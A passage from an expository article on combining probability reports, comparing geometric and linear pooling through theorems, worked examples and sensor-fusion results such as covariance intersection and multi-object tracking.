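where ξ is any fixed, bounded, positive function, such as the opinion of the person doing the pooling. Requiring a unanimous report to survive makes ξ constant and gives back the geometric pool. Koliander and colleagues add that this version depends on the quantity being continuous. On a question with separate outcomes, the weaker condition and external Bayesianity also allow some negative weights.

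These theorems are only as persuasive as their conditions. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions technical and "arguably not independently compelling", and conclude that the geometric pool still lacks a fully convincing justification of this kind. The likelihood principle is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality, since it simply requires that the pooled ratio between two outcomes not depend on a third outcome.

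Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved a similar theorem for the linear pool. If there are more than two outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that preserve unanimity and make the pooled probability of any event, such as "A or B is guilty", depend only on the sources' probabilities for that event. Koliander and colleagues show that the only rule with both this event-by-event property and external Bayesianity is a dictatorship. This is because the event-by-event property forces the rule to be a linear pool with fixed weights, but updating multiplies the weights by the mᵢ, so they stay fixed for all reports and all evidence only if one source has all the weight.

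### Agreement with full Bayesian updating

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, hold the two pools to a more demanding standard, the distribution that someone with the sources' prior and all their evidence would reach. They assume a finite set of outcomes and a common prior that gives every outcome a positive probability. Each source then privately learns a subset that contains the true outcome. Everyone knows in advance which subsets each source might learn. Each source reports its whole updated distribution, not only its probability for one event.

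Suppose outcomes 1 to 5 are equally likely at first. One source learns that the outcome is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other learns that it is 2, 3 or 5. Only 2 and 3 are compatible with both, so each has probability one half given all the evidence.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Linear pool | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
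| Geometric pool | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric pool is exactly right, and the linear pool leaves 42% on outcomes that one source knows to be false. As with the two coin tosses earlier, evidence that only rules outcomes out keeps its full force in the geometric pool, whatever the weights, as long as they are positive and sum to one. (Baccelli and Stewart also allow negative weights, but a negative power of a zero probability is undefined.)

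They prove that, under these assumptions, geometric pooling is the only rule that always gives the full Bayesian answer. The linear pool, with positive weights, gives it only when all the sources have learnt the same thing. If two sources have learnt different things, one of them gives zero probability to some outcome that the other considers possible. The linear pool gives that outcome positive probability, although its full Bayesian probability is zero.

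In this setting, the geometric pool also stays the same if the sources hear one another's reports and update on them. In the example, both sources would then assign probability 0.5 to each of outcomes 2 and 3. The geometric pool would remain at 0.5 for each, while the linear pool would rise from 0.29 to 0.5.

In the three-source example, the geometric pool gave 10.5 to 1 instead of 24 to 1 because each source reported only a probability for the claim. To fit Baccelli and Stewart's assumptions, each would have to report a distribution over every combination of the claim and the possible results of the trial, the talk and the dataset. There are sixteen combinations if each result has two possibilities. Each source would give zero to any combination that contradicts what it has seen, so only two would have a nonzero probability in the geometric pool, the claim being true or false given all three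 actual results. Every source would already put the odds between these two at 24 to 1. Source 1, for example, has not seen the dataset but knows how much each possible result would matter. The geometric pool would then give the right answer, while the linear pool would still give the claim 91.2%.

The theorem therefore depends heavily on the sources agreeing in advance about what every possible piece of evidence would mean. Baccelli and Stewart relax the common prior a little. The geometric pool still works if the sources agree on the ratios between the probabilities of the outcomes that nobody has excluded, even if their priors differed elsewhere. But if no source has excluded anything, this condition requires all the reports to be identical, so the theorem does not cover people who disagree without ruling anything out, such as the two detectives in their original positions.

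Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that the geometric pool generally needs the sources' full distributions, while the linear pool can combine their probabilities for a single event. They find, however, that comparing two events under the geometric pool requires only the sources' probabilities for the outcomes within those events.

### When the linear pool is exactly right

Dietrich and List hold that fairness can justify linear pooling but epistemic considerations cannot. However, the linear pool is the correct probability in at least one situation, where one of several alternatives is true, nobody knows which, and each report gives the correct probability under one of them.

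Tammet and colleagues use the example of an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". A claim has a 30% chance of being true if the question concerns the English city and an 80% chance if it concerns the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the probability that the claim is true is the linear pool, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The geometric pool gives 57% and the multiplicative pool, with an even prior, gives 63%. Neither report is evidence about the case that the other describes, so there is no reason to multiply them. In their simulation of such questions, the frequency of true claims matched the linear pool for every pair of reports they tried.

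Here the weights are the probabilities of the alternatives. Koliander and colleagues make the same connection for statistical models. If exactly one of several models is correct and wᵢ is the probability that it is model i, averaging the models' predictions with these weights gives the overall probability. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging.

Suppose the sources in the order-of-updating example, with priors of 50% and 10%, are two models that are equally likely to be correct and agree about how the evidence depends on the claim. The correct probability after the evidence is then 79%, which is the result of pooling before updating. The evidence was more probable under the 50% model, so that model's weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.74. Updating first and then averaging with the old weights ignores this change and gives 70%. The geometric pool gives 75% in either order, which is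 also wrong.

Using the same evidence to update both the models and their weights counts it only once. The new weight contains the factor mᵢ and the updated report contains 1/mᵢ, so their product is proportional to wᵢpᵢ(x)L(x), which contains the likelihood once.

The linear pool is therefore consistent over time if its weights are updated on the evidence, but updating them requires knowing how probable each source thought the evidence was. A committee that sees only its members' final opinions does not have these probabilities. Collecting them makes sense for someone who believes that exactly one source has the right model, but there is no reason to treat the weights as probabilities if one believes that every source has part of the truth.

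The choice of pool also matters less for a yes-or-no verdict than for a probability. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two equally weighted reports on a yes-or-no question, the linear pool, the geometric pool and the plain rescaled product always fall on the same side of 50%. Each exceeds 50% exactly when the two reports add up to more than 100%, so counting right and wrong answers at that threshold cannot show which rule gives better probabilities.

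### Arithmetic averages in sensor fusion

Some engineers prefer the linear pool for combining sensors whose errors may be correlated to an unknown degree, the same problem that led others to the geometric pool. Li, Xin and colleagues (2021) set out the case for the linear pool in *Some Statistic and Information-theoretic Results on Arithmetic Average Density Fusion*.

However correlated the sources' errors are, the squared error of the averaged position is never larger than the weighted average of the sources' squared errors, because the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. Li and colleagues prove that the error is strictly below that bound when the sources' errors are independent and unbiased. With n equally accurate sources, the mean squared error then falls to 1/n of a single source's. If all the sources make the same error because they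 rely on the same data, averaging leaves that error unchanged.

The linear pool also becomes wider when the sources disagree, because its variance is the weighted average of the sources' variances plus the weighted variance of their means. For the earlier pair of sensors centred on −2.5 and +2.5, the linear pool has a variance of 1 + 6.25 = 7.25, or a standard deviation of 2.7, while the geometric pool's standard deviation stays at 1. Li and colleagues argue that the geometric pool is fragile because its spread depends only on the sources' stated precision, so if one source is overconfident, the pool probably will be too.

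Their other argument concerns faulty sensors. If the object is at +2.5 and the other sensor is broken, the linear pool's density at the true position is about 0.2, 11 times the geometric pool's. If both sensors are working and the object is at 0, the geometric pool's density there is 23 times the linear pool's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say which rule has done better in a given case without knowing the true position. It is still possible to judge which case is more likely. Two working sensors with independent errors of this size would disagree by 5 or more only about once in 2,500 pairs of readings. If sensors fail more often than that, a disagreement this large probably means one has failed.

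The linear pool also keeps both possibilities open until more data arrive. Suppose a third sensor, equally precise, then reports +2.3. Updating the linear pool multiplies each hump's weight by how well that hump predicted the new reading, so the weight of the hump near −2.5 falls from 50% to about 0.3%. The same reading moves the centre of the geometric pool only from 0 to +1.15. A drawback of keeping both humps is that the number of humps grows each time sensors exchange estimates. The linear-pool trackers that Li and colleagues describe merge humps only when they are close together, since merging distant ones would lose the advantage of keeping both possibilities.

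## In what other ways do the geometric and linear pools differ?

The geometric pool multiplies reports and the linear pool adds them, so they also differ in how they treat outcomes that have zero probability in some reports, whether the result depends on how a question is divided into outcomes, and whether independent quantities stay independent.

### One source's zero is a veto

The geometric pool gives an outcome zero probability if any source with positive weight does, while the linear pool does so only if every such source does. Suppose ten equally weighted forecasters answer a yes-or-no question, and nine of them report 90% for "yes". The table shows how the two pools change as the tenth becomes more certain of "no".

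| Tenth forecaster's report | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 81% | 74% |
| One in a million | 81% | 64% |
| One in a billion | 81% | 48% |
| 0 | 81% | 0 |

Lowering the tenth forecaster's weight reduces the effect of a tiny probability but not of a zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Later evidence cannot raise the pooled probability above zero either, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by a likelihood.

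The usual defence is that a zero expresses certainty, and that Bayes' rule also keeps a zero at zero. If the tenth forecaster has proof that the answer is "no", 0 is right and 81% is badly wrong. Baccelli and Stewart's argument for the geometric pool relies on zeros like this, which reflect what a source has learnt. But a zero can also come from rounding, from a model that omits a possibility, or from a sensor that does not cover part of an area, and a pooler who sees only the report cannot tell which kind it is.

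Dietrich and List require reports to be positive for geometric pooling, so someone must replace any zeros, and the pooled probability depends on the replacement. With two equally weighted reports of 90% and 0, replacing the zero with 1% gives a geometric pool of 23%, but replacing it with 0.01% gives 3%.

Another repair is to use one of the rules between the two pools, the Hölder means with α above zero. Koliander and colleagues note that these rules give positive probability wherever any source does, and suggest them for risk-averse people. With α = ½, reports of 90% and 0 pool to 34%. But these rules lose external Bayesianity, and for most values of α the rescaling constant has no exact formula, even when the reports are bell curves.

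### Merging outcomes changes the geometric pool

Suppose two forecasters divide tomorrow's weather into three outcomes: a dry day, rain in the morning only, and rain in the afternoon only. Both give a dry day a 50% chance, but they disagree about when any rain would fall.

| | Dry | Morning rain | Afternoon rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
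| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric pool | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The weighted products are 0.5 for a dry day and √(0.49 × 0.01) = 0.07 for each kind of rain. The three products total 0.64, so a dry day gets 0.5/0.64 = 0.78, although both forecasters put it at 0.50. If we merge the two kinds of rain before pooling, both reports become (0.50, 0.50), and the geometric pool is the same.

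A short calculation shows where the lost probability goes. For any event, such as "rain", adding up the weighted products of the outcomes inside it gives

(weighted geometric mean of the sources' probabilities for the event) × overlap

The overlap is the weighted product of the sources' probabilities given the event, summed over the event's outcomes. It equals one if all the sources divide the event in the same way, and is smaller otherwise. Given rain, the forecasters' distributions over morning and afternoon are (0.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.98), so their overlap is 2 × √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.28. Before rescaling, rain therefore gets 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 instead of 0.5. The geometric pool lowers the probability of an event when the sources disagree about its details.

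Splitting an outcome changes nothing if the forecasters agree on how its probability divides. For example, splitting "rain" by the result of a fair coin toss leaves its overlap at one. But if the forecasters also disagreed as sharply about whether a dry day would be calm or windy, splitting "dry" into those two outcomes would bring its pooled probability back down to 50%. Whoever writes the list of outcomes can therefore influence the result, which Dietrich and List call agenda manipulation. They note that a rule that pools each event separately is immune to it. Under such a rule, adding "hail" to the agenda cannot change the probability of "snow".

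Defenders of the geometric pool can reply that the details of the forecasts carry information. Suppose both forecasters began with a probability of one third for each outcome and then saw private, independent evidence. One has nearly ruled out afternoon rain and the other has nearly ruled out morning rain, so together they have good evidence for a dry day. The multiplicative pool, which is correct in this case, gives a dry day a probability of 96%. The geometric pool's 78% is too low, but closer than the linear pool's 50%.

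The reply fails if both forecasters have studied the same data and differ only in how they model the timing of rain. Their disagreement is then irrelevant to whether it will rain, so 50% is the natural answer. This is awkward for the geometric pool, because the case for it is otherwise strongest when forecasters share evidence.

### Only linear pools treat each event separately

We could require the pooled probability of rain to depend only on the sources' probabilities of rain. By a theorem of Aczél and Wagner and of McConway, when there are more than two outcomes, only linear pools meet this requirement for every event and preserve unanimity. In Dietrich and List's version of the theorem, the rule must also accept every combination of reports, including reports with zeros. Their version doesn't assume that the rule uses the same formula for every event, but it implies that all the formulas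 are the same weighted average.

The main step is easy to follow if we assume from the start that every event has the same formula, F. Let a and b be the lists of the sources' probabilities for two events that cannot both happen. Pooled probabilities must add up as ordinary probabilities do, so

F(a) + F(b) = F(a + b)

The only functions that satisfy this and stay between zero and one are weighted sums with non-negative weights. An event that is certain must have a pooled probability of one, so the weights sum to one. The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because the only requirement is then that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to one, and the geometric pool meets it.

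Unanimity is also necessary. Koliander and colleagues show that, without it, the rule for probability densities can include an extra fixed distribution with its own weight, such as the pooler's own opinion. McConway proved that a rule pools each event separately if and only if it gives the same answer whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling, so a rule that passes the weather test for every event must have this form.

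Under the theorem, linear pooling gives each member the same weight for every event. A panel might want to give a climatologist more weight on temperature and an oceanographer more weight on sea level, but Dietrich and List point out that if the weights vary between events, the pooled probabilities may no longer be additive. They also doubt that every event should be pooled separately. They see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for "snow or wind", and not also on their probabilities for snow and for wind.

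Removing outcomes, unlike merging them, does not disturb the geometric pool. The ratios between the remaining outcomes stay the same, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains. This property is a special case of external Bayesianity.

### Two sensors can agree that an object exists and lose it

The effect of merging causes practical trouble in tracking, where a system must judge both whether an object exists and where it is. One common representation, the *labelled multi-Bernoulli density*, is a list of candidate objects, each with its own label. For each candidate, sensor i reports a probability rᵢ that the object exists and a density sᵢ for its location if it does. Battistelli, Chisci and colleagues (2015), in *Average Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Random Finite Sets*, give the formula for pooling such reports geometrically. For two equally weighted sensors, the pooled probability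 of existence is

r = √(r₁r₂) · O ÷ [√((1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)) + √(r₁r₂) · O]

where O is the overlap of the two location densities, the integral of √(s₁(x)s₂(x)). "The object exists" is an event that merges all the object's possible locations, just as "rain" merged morning and afternoon. If both sensors are 90% sure that the object exists and O is 0.2, then

r = 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 64%

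Two sensors can agree on the best estimate of an object's location and still have an overlap of 0.2. A radar may measure distance well and direction poorly, so that its uncertainty forms a long, thin ellipse. If two such radars view an object from directions at right angles, their ellipses cross. When both ellipses have the same centre and each is ten times as long as it is wide, the overlap is 20/101, or about 0.2. The sensors complement each other, yet the pool is much less sure than either sensor that anything is there.

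The probability of existence falls because geometric pooling minimises the average information gain. If the object exists, any pooled distribution for its location has an average gain of at least −log 0.2 = 1.61 nats relative to the two location reports. "No object" has no location, so it adds no such gain. Keeping the probability of existence at 90% would give an average gain of 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.45 nats. Lowering it to 64% reduces the total to 1.27 nats, including the gain from moving away from 90%.

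*Fusion of finite set distributions* analyses this fault in detail. When two sensors report the same probability of existence, the pooled probability is lower if their location densities differ at all. In one example, both sensors report 80%, but the pooled probability eventually falls below 50% as their elliptical location densities become more elongated. Since 50% is the usual threshold for deciding that an object exists, the tracker would then miss an object that both sensors had probably found.

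The error grows with the number of objects. If each sensor models the number of objects as a Poisson distribution with the same mean, the pooled mean is O times that mean. Two sensors that each expect ten objects, with an overlap of O = 0.2, would have a pooled mean of two.

*Fusion of finite set distributions* solves this by pooling the number of objects and their locations separately, using the geometric pool for both. The two reports of 80% then pool to 80%, however little the locations overlap. But separate pooling loses a guarantee of the ordinary geometric pool, which never gives an exact arrangement of objects a density below the lower of the two reported densities. That guarantee does not cover the probability of existence, which adds up the density over many arrangements.

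The linear pool is another remedy. Gao and colleagues show that its probability of existence is the weighted average of the reports, so two reports of 90% give 90%. It also handles missed detections better. If one sensor reports 90% and the other misses the object and reports 1%, the linear pool with equal weights gives 45.5%, while the geometric pool gives 23% even if the location densities are identical.

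Defenders of the geometric pool argue that it suppresses false alarms, because only one sensor is likely to report each one and the pool multiplies the sensors' probabilities. Gao and colleagues compared the methods over 200 simulated runs with ten sensors and eight moving targets. When each sensor detected a target 98% of the time, the two pools performed similarly. At 50%, the linear pool was better, especially at counting targets, and the geometric pool did worse than sensors that shared nothing. When detections were frequent but there were many false alarms, the geometric pool was better. These results support using the geometric pool against false alarms, but they don't justify lowering the probability that an object exists because two good sensors are precise in different directions.

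### Independence that every source accepts

Geometric pooling does better than linear pooling when the sources regard several quantities as independent, because it preserves that independence. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example with two agents who both treat two events as independent. One agent gives both events a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The geometric pool gives the events probabilities of 0.667 and 0.551, and gives their joint occurrence 0.367, which is the product of the two. The linear pool gives the events 0.65 and 0.55, and gives their joint occurrence 0.365. The product is 0.3575, so the events are no longer independent.

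The gap is larger when the sources disagree more. Suppose two sources both treat two events as independent, but one gives each event a 90% probability and the other gives each 10%. Both pools give each event 50%. In the geometric pool, learning that one event has happened leaves the other at 50%, but in the linear pool it raises the other to 82%.

The geometric pool preserves independence because each report is a product with one factor for each quantity, and raising such products to powers and multiplying them gives another product of the same kind. Adding them, as the linear pool does, generally does not. A defender of the linear pool can reply that the dependence it introduces is sensible if one source is right and nobody knows which. The first event is then strong evidence that the source which gave it 90% is right, and this makes the second event more likely too.

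Geometric pooling does not preserve every independence that the sources agree on. Pennock and Wellman prove that it preserves the independence of two quantities given all the others. But it generally makes two independent causes of a common effect dependent. Suppose the sources agree that each cause has an independent 50% chance, and that neither cause alone would produce the effect. If both causes occur, one source gives the effect 90% and the other gives it 10%. Their distributions for the effect then have an overlap of 0.6 when both causes occur and one otherwise. This disagreement about the effect again lowers the probability of the event in which it arises, as the pooled probability of both causes falls from 25% to 0.6/3.6, or about 17%. Each cause has a pooled probability of 44% overall, so independence would require 44% × 44%, or about 20%.

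Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that, with five or more outcomes, no rule that draws on more than one source preserves every independence on which the sources agree, if the pooled ratio between two outcomes depends only on the reports for those outcomes. Dietrich and List do not think this a serious loss, because some independences are accidental. They would preserve only those that reflect how causes are connected.

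### Bell curves stay bell curves

The geometric pool of Gaussian reports is Gaussian, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic and a weighted average of quadratics is quadratic. As in covariance intersection, the pool's *precision* (one divided by the variance) is the weighted average of the sources' precisions, and its mean is the average of their means, with each mean weighted by its source's weight times its precision.

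Suppose two equally weighted sensors report Gaussian distributions with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Their precisions are 1 and 0.25, which average to 0.625, so the geometric pool has a standard deviation of 1.26. Its mean is (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 3) ÷ 1.25 = 0.6, which is closer to the more precise sensor's mean. The linear pool is a mixture of the two distributions, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.18. These are easy to calculate, but as Koliander and colleagues note, they don't fully describe the mixture, which can be lopsided or have several peaks.

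The geometric pool of two bell curves is another bell curve. This is convenient in tracking, because the pooled estimate is the starting point for the next round of measurements, and a system built for bell curves can use it directly. Two Poisson models of many objects also pool geometrically to a Poisson model. Their linear pool is generally not a Poisson model, so Gao and colleagues replace it with the Poisson model that loses the least information from the reports.

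The linear pool can have the advantage when each sensor already reports a mixture of bell curves. Pooling such reports linearly gives exactly another mixture, though with more components. The geometric pool raises each mixture to a power, which generally does not give a mixture of bell curves, so trackers must use extra computation to approximate it.

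## Is the geometric pool cautious enough when the overlap is unknown?

If Gaussian reports do not overstate their own precision, their geometric pool does not overstate the precision of the combined estimate, however the sources' errors are related. This guarantee is the main attraction of covariance intersection, which Clark and Campbell mention has been used on the Mars rover in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters*. The guarantee does not extend to non-Gaussian reports, and the pool is overconfident in a small example below.

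### What "conservative" means

A Gaussian report gives an estimate and a variance. The estimate's mean squared error is its average squared distance from the truth over many repetitions. Li and colleagues call an estimate *conservative* if its stated variance is at least as large as its mean squared error. With several quantities, such as the two coordinates of a position, a covariance matrix replaces the variance, and the condition must hold in every direction. Many engineers say "consistent" instead of "conservative". The property matters most where overconfidence is dangerous. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) gives collision avoidance as an example.

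A pooling rule has to work without knowing how the sources' errors are related. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, therefore say that a rule "preserves conservativeness" if conservative inputs always lead to a conservative output, whatever the joint covariance of the input errors. The rule must give one stated covariance that is large enough for every possible correlation.

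### Covariance intersection and its proof

The geometric pool of two Gaussians is itself a Gaussian. If the reports have means m₁ and m₂, variances V₁ and V₂, and weights w and 1 − w, the pool's variance V and mean m satisfy

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

m = V × [w m₁/V₁ + (1 − w) m₂/V₂]

These are the formulas of covariance intersection, with variances in place of matrices and reciprocals in place of matrix inverses. Noack, Orguner and Hanebeck, in *Nonlinear Decentralized Data Fusion with Generalized Inverse Covariance Intersection*, describe the same calculation in two steps. Raising a Gaussian to the power w divides its variance by w, so the rule first enlarges each variance (doubling it if the weights are equal) and then multiplies the reports as if they were independent.

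The proof that this is conservative takes a few lines. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two estimates and e the error of the pooled estimate. Subtracting the true value from each mean in the formula for m gives

e/V = w(e₁/V₁) + (1 − w)(e₂/V₂)

The right-hand side is a weighted average, and the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares:

(e/V)² ≤ w(e₁/V₁)² + (1 − w)(e₂/V₂)²

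The inputs are conservative, so over many repetitions the average of e₁² is at most V₁ and the average of e₂² is at most V₂. The right-hand side therefore averages at most w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂, which is 1/V. Multiplying by V² shows that the average of e² is at most V, so the pool is also conservative.

The argument doesn't use the correlation between e₁ and e₂, so the result holds for any correlation. The argument also works for any number of sources and, with several quantities, for each direction separately. It requires that the stated variances be large enough and that the weights not depend on the estimates, but the errors need not follow a bell curve. The Chernoff weights, which put the pool equally far from both reports, generally depend on the gap between the estimates, so the proof doesn't cover them.

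### Two estimates of the same quantity

Suppose two sources each accurately report a variance of 1, and their errors have correlation ρ. With equal weights, the product of the reports, the geometric pool and the linear pool all have the same mean, which is the average of the two estimates. The true error variance of that average is (1 + ρ)/2. In the simplest case, where each source starts from a flat prior and averages equally precise measurements, ρ is the fraction of its measurements that the other source also used.

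The three rules attach different variances to this average. The product's variance is 1/2, the geometric pool's is 1, and the linear pool's is 1 plus a quarter of the squared gap between the estimates. The squared gap averages 2(1 − ρ), which gives the last column of the table.

| Correlation ρ | True error variance | Product | Geometric pool | Linear pool (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
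| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |

The product is right only when the errors are independent, and *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) says this assumption "fails routinely" when several robots work together. The geometric pool is right only when the errors are identical, and *State Estimation* (2026) calls covariance intersection pessimistic because it treats all the sources' data as totally correlated. This pessimism grows with the number of sources. If ten equally good sources have independent errors, the pooled variance is ten times too large.

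The linear pool is the most cautious of the three, but its caution is misplaced here because its variance is largest when the errors are independent, which is when the average is more accurate. With Gaussian errors of equal variance, the gap between the two estimates does not indicate how far their average is from the truth. A wide gap is a reason for doubt only if one of the sources might be faulty.

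### No rule can promise more

When ρ is unknown, no weighted average of the estimates can guarantee a variance below 1 in this example, because ρ could be 1. In that case the two errors are the same number, so every weighted average has that error too, and its variance is 1.

Among unbiased rules that combine two estimates linearly and are always conservative, covariance intersection with the best weight has the smallest stated covariance, measured, for example, by its determinant or trace. Trumpf and colleagues credit this general result to Reinhardt and others in 2015, and extended it to estimates that each cover only some of the quantities of interest.

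For a single quantity, the optimal version of covariance intersection is not very useful, because it gives all the weight to the more precise source. The pooled variance always lies between V₁ and V₂, so no other weighting does better. Pooling helps when the sources are precise about different quantities. For example, two radars might view an object from directions at right angles, one with a variance of 1 east-west and 100 north-south and the other with the reverse. With equal weights, the pooled variance in each direction is 1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 1.98, compared with 100 for each radar alone in its less precise direction.

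Covariance intersection gets its name from a picture in which each covariance is drawn as an ellipse. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that if the correlation were known, the ellipse for the best combined estimate would always lie inside the intersection of the two ellipses. Covariance intersection gives an ellipse that encloses the whole intersection. For the two radars, the intersection is nearly a square, and the pool's ellipse is the circle through its four corners.

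### When a source overstates its precision

The guarantee fails if an input is not conservative. Suppose the second source in the two-estimate example reports a variance of 1 but has a true error variance of 4. Even if the errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, while the geometric pool still has a variance of 1.

Sharma, Tharmarasa and colleagues (2024), in *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies*, state that the linear pool remains conservative even when one of the reports is not. That is true here if the errors are independent, because the squared gap averages 5 and the linear pool's variance averages 2.25, well above the actual error variance of 1.25. But if the errors are perfectly correlated, with the second source's error always twice the first's, the average is off by 1.5 times the first error, an error variance of 2.25.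 The gap is smaller because the errors move together, so the linear pool's variance averages only 1.25. The linear pool therefore protects against an overconfident source when the sources' errors are independent, but not necessarily when the sources share errors.

### Reports that are not Gaussian

Engineers are mostly interested in the geometric pool for problems where reports have several peaks or long tails. Hurley gave an information-theoretic argument for using the rule there. Sharma and colleagues credit Hurley with relating covariance intersection to the Chernoff information. The pool at the Chernoff weights is a fair compromise between the reports, but this argument uses only distances from the reports, so it doesn't show how far the pool's stated certainty can exceed its accuracy.

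Bailey, Julier and Agamennoni (2012), in *On conservative fusion of information with unknown non-Gaussian dependence*, examined what "conservative" could mean for distributions of any shape. They looked at how a rule counts common information and at the role of entropy, and concluded that the geometric pool is both conservative and effective. Whether one agrees depends on how "conservative" is defined.

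One possible standard for caution is that no item of evidence may count more than once. The geometric pool always meets this standard, but counting evidence less than once can also produce overconfidence. In the earlier example, the pool gave a claim 75% when the full evidence supported 37.5%.

Entropy is another candidate measure of caution, but geometric pooling can lower it. Sharma and colleagues cite a proof that pooling increases entropy when the exponents are positive, and they take this as indirect proof that the pool is conservative. Raising a single report to a power between zero and one, and rescaling, does make it more spread out, but multiplying the flattened reports can undo this. The two weather forecasters who agreed on a 50% chance of a dry day but disagreed about the timing of rain each had an entropy of 0.74 nats, while their geometric pool has 0.68.

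A pool that is more confident than its sources is not necessarily overconfident, because the sources may have independent evidence. A fairer test uses the definition that works for Gaussians and compares the pool's variance with its squared error, averaged over many cases. The geometric pool can fail this test even when both sources are perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that outcomes they give a 9% probability happen 9% of the time.

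Suppose an object is at −1, 0 or +1. Each source always gives position 0 a probability of 90%, one side 9% and the other side 1%, and it leans left and right equally often. Each report has a variance of 0.094. When both sources lean the same way, their reports are identical and so is the pool. When they lean opposite ways, the geometric means are 0.9 for position 0 and √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 for each side. After normalizing, the pool gives position 0 a probability of 94% and has a variance of only 0.0625.

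If the sources' evidence is independent once the position is fixed, they lean opposite ways 47% of the time. In those cases the pool's variance averages 0.079, but its mean squared error is 0.091. Entropy also understates the uncertainty, averaging 0.32 nats against an average logarithmic score penalty of 0.34. Changing the overlap between the sources changes how often they disagree, but when they do, the pool's variance is still too low on average. This is the same effect that raised the chance of a dry day. When the sources disagree about which side the object might be on, pooling raises the probability that it is on neither.

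The linear pool passes this test for reports of any shape, because its squared error is at most the weighted average of the sources' squared errors and its variance is at least the weighted average of their variances. So if the sources' variances are large enough on average, the pool's variance is too. In the example, the linear pool's variance averages 0.097.

The geometric pool keeps its guarantee under the logarithmic score, so it can be a good forecast that is slightly overconfident. Sharma and colleagues also mention a formal definition of conservativeness, based on entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that both pools satisfy. The geometric pool meets this definition but fails the test above, so the definition does not rule out this kind of overconfidence. According to Noack and colleagues, what counts as conservative for general densities is still an open question.

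They also give an example in which the geometric pool puts probability in the wrong place. Two sources share evidence that an object is near 0, represented by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each also has private evidence that the object is near −3 or near +3. One source's evidence favours +3 by 99 to 1, and the other's favours −3 by the same margin. Multiplying the reports and dividing out the shared evidence gives the correct answer, which has large humps at −2 and +2, a small one at 0, and a 14% chance that the object is within 1 unit of 0. The geometric pool with equal weights puts that chance at 40%, almost as high as the 44% from simply multiplying the reports. An object near 0 would fit both sources' private evidence poorly, whereas an object near +2 or −2 would mean only that one source's unlikely alternative was right. The geometric pool weakens this contrast by taking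 a square root.

### Using partial knowledge of the overlap

Covariance intersection must allow for every correlation, but engineers often know something about the overlap. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) expresses this knowledge as a set of admissible covariances and requires the stated covariance to be large enough for all of them. The stated covariance can therefore be smaller when the set is smaller.

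*Split covariance intersection* applies this to errors that have two parts, one certainly independent of the other source's error and one that may not be, and inflates only the doubtful part. In the example with two estimates of variance 1, suppose half of each variance comes from the sensor's own electrical noise. With equal weights, the rule doubles the other half, so each variance becomes 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying the reports then gives a variance of 0.75, which is the true error variance in the worst case, when the doubtful parts are identical.

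*Inverse covariance intersection* assumes that each source combined some unknown common evidence with independent evidence of its own. If the common evidence were known, it could be divided out. The rule instead subtracts an upper bound on it:

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂ − 1/(ωV₁ + (1 − ω)V₂)

Here ω is a number from zero to one. For a single quantity, this rule is no better than taking the more precise source, because all of the weaker source's evidence might be shared. It can do better with several quantities. For the two radars, with ω at one half, the pooled variance in each direction is 1/(1 + 0.01 − 1/50.5), or 1.01, compared with 1.98 under covariance intersection and 0.99 if we treat the radars as independent. One radar provides almost no information about the east-west position and the other almost none about the north-south position, so they can't have much evidence in common. Noack and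 colleagues report a proof that, for any weight in covariance intersection, the inverse rule with the weights swapped gives a covariance that is no larger.

This improvement depends on the assumption that the sources share evidence and nothing else. Suppose both radars use the same faulty clock, which causes all of their error in measuring distance. The clock then shifts one radar's east-west estimate and the other's north-south estimate by the same amount, and the combined position has an error variance of about 2 along the diagonal. Inverse covariance intersection still gives a variance of 1.01 in every direction, which is too small. The 1.98 from covariance intersection remains large enough, because that rule weights the estimates slightly differently and its error variance along the diagonal is about 1.97.

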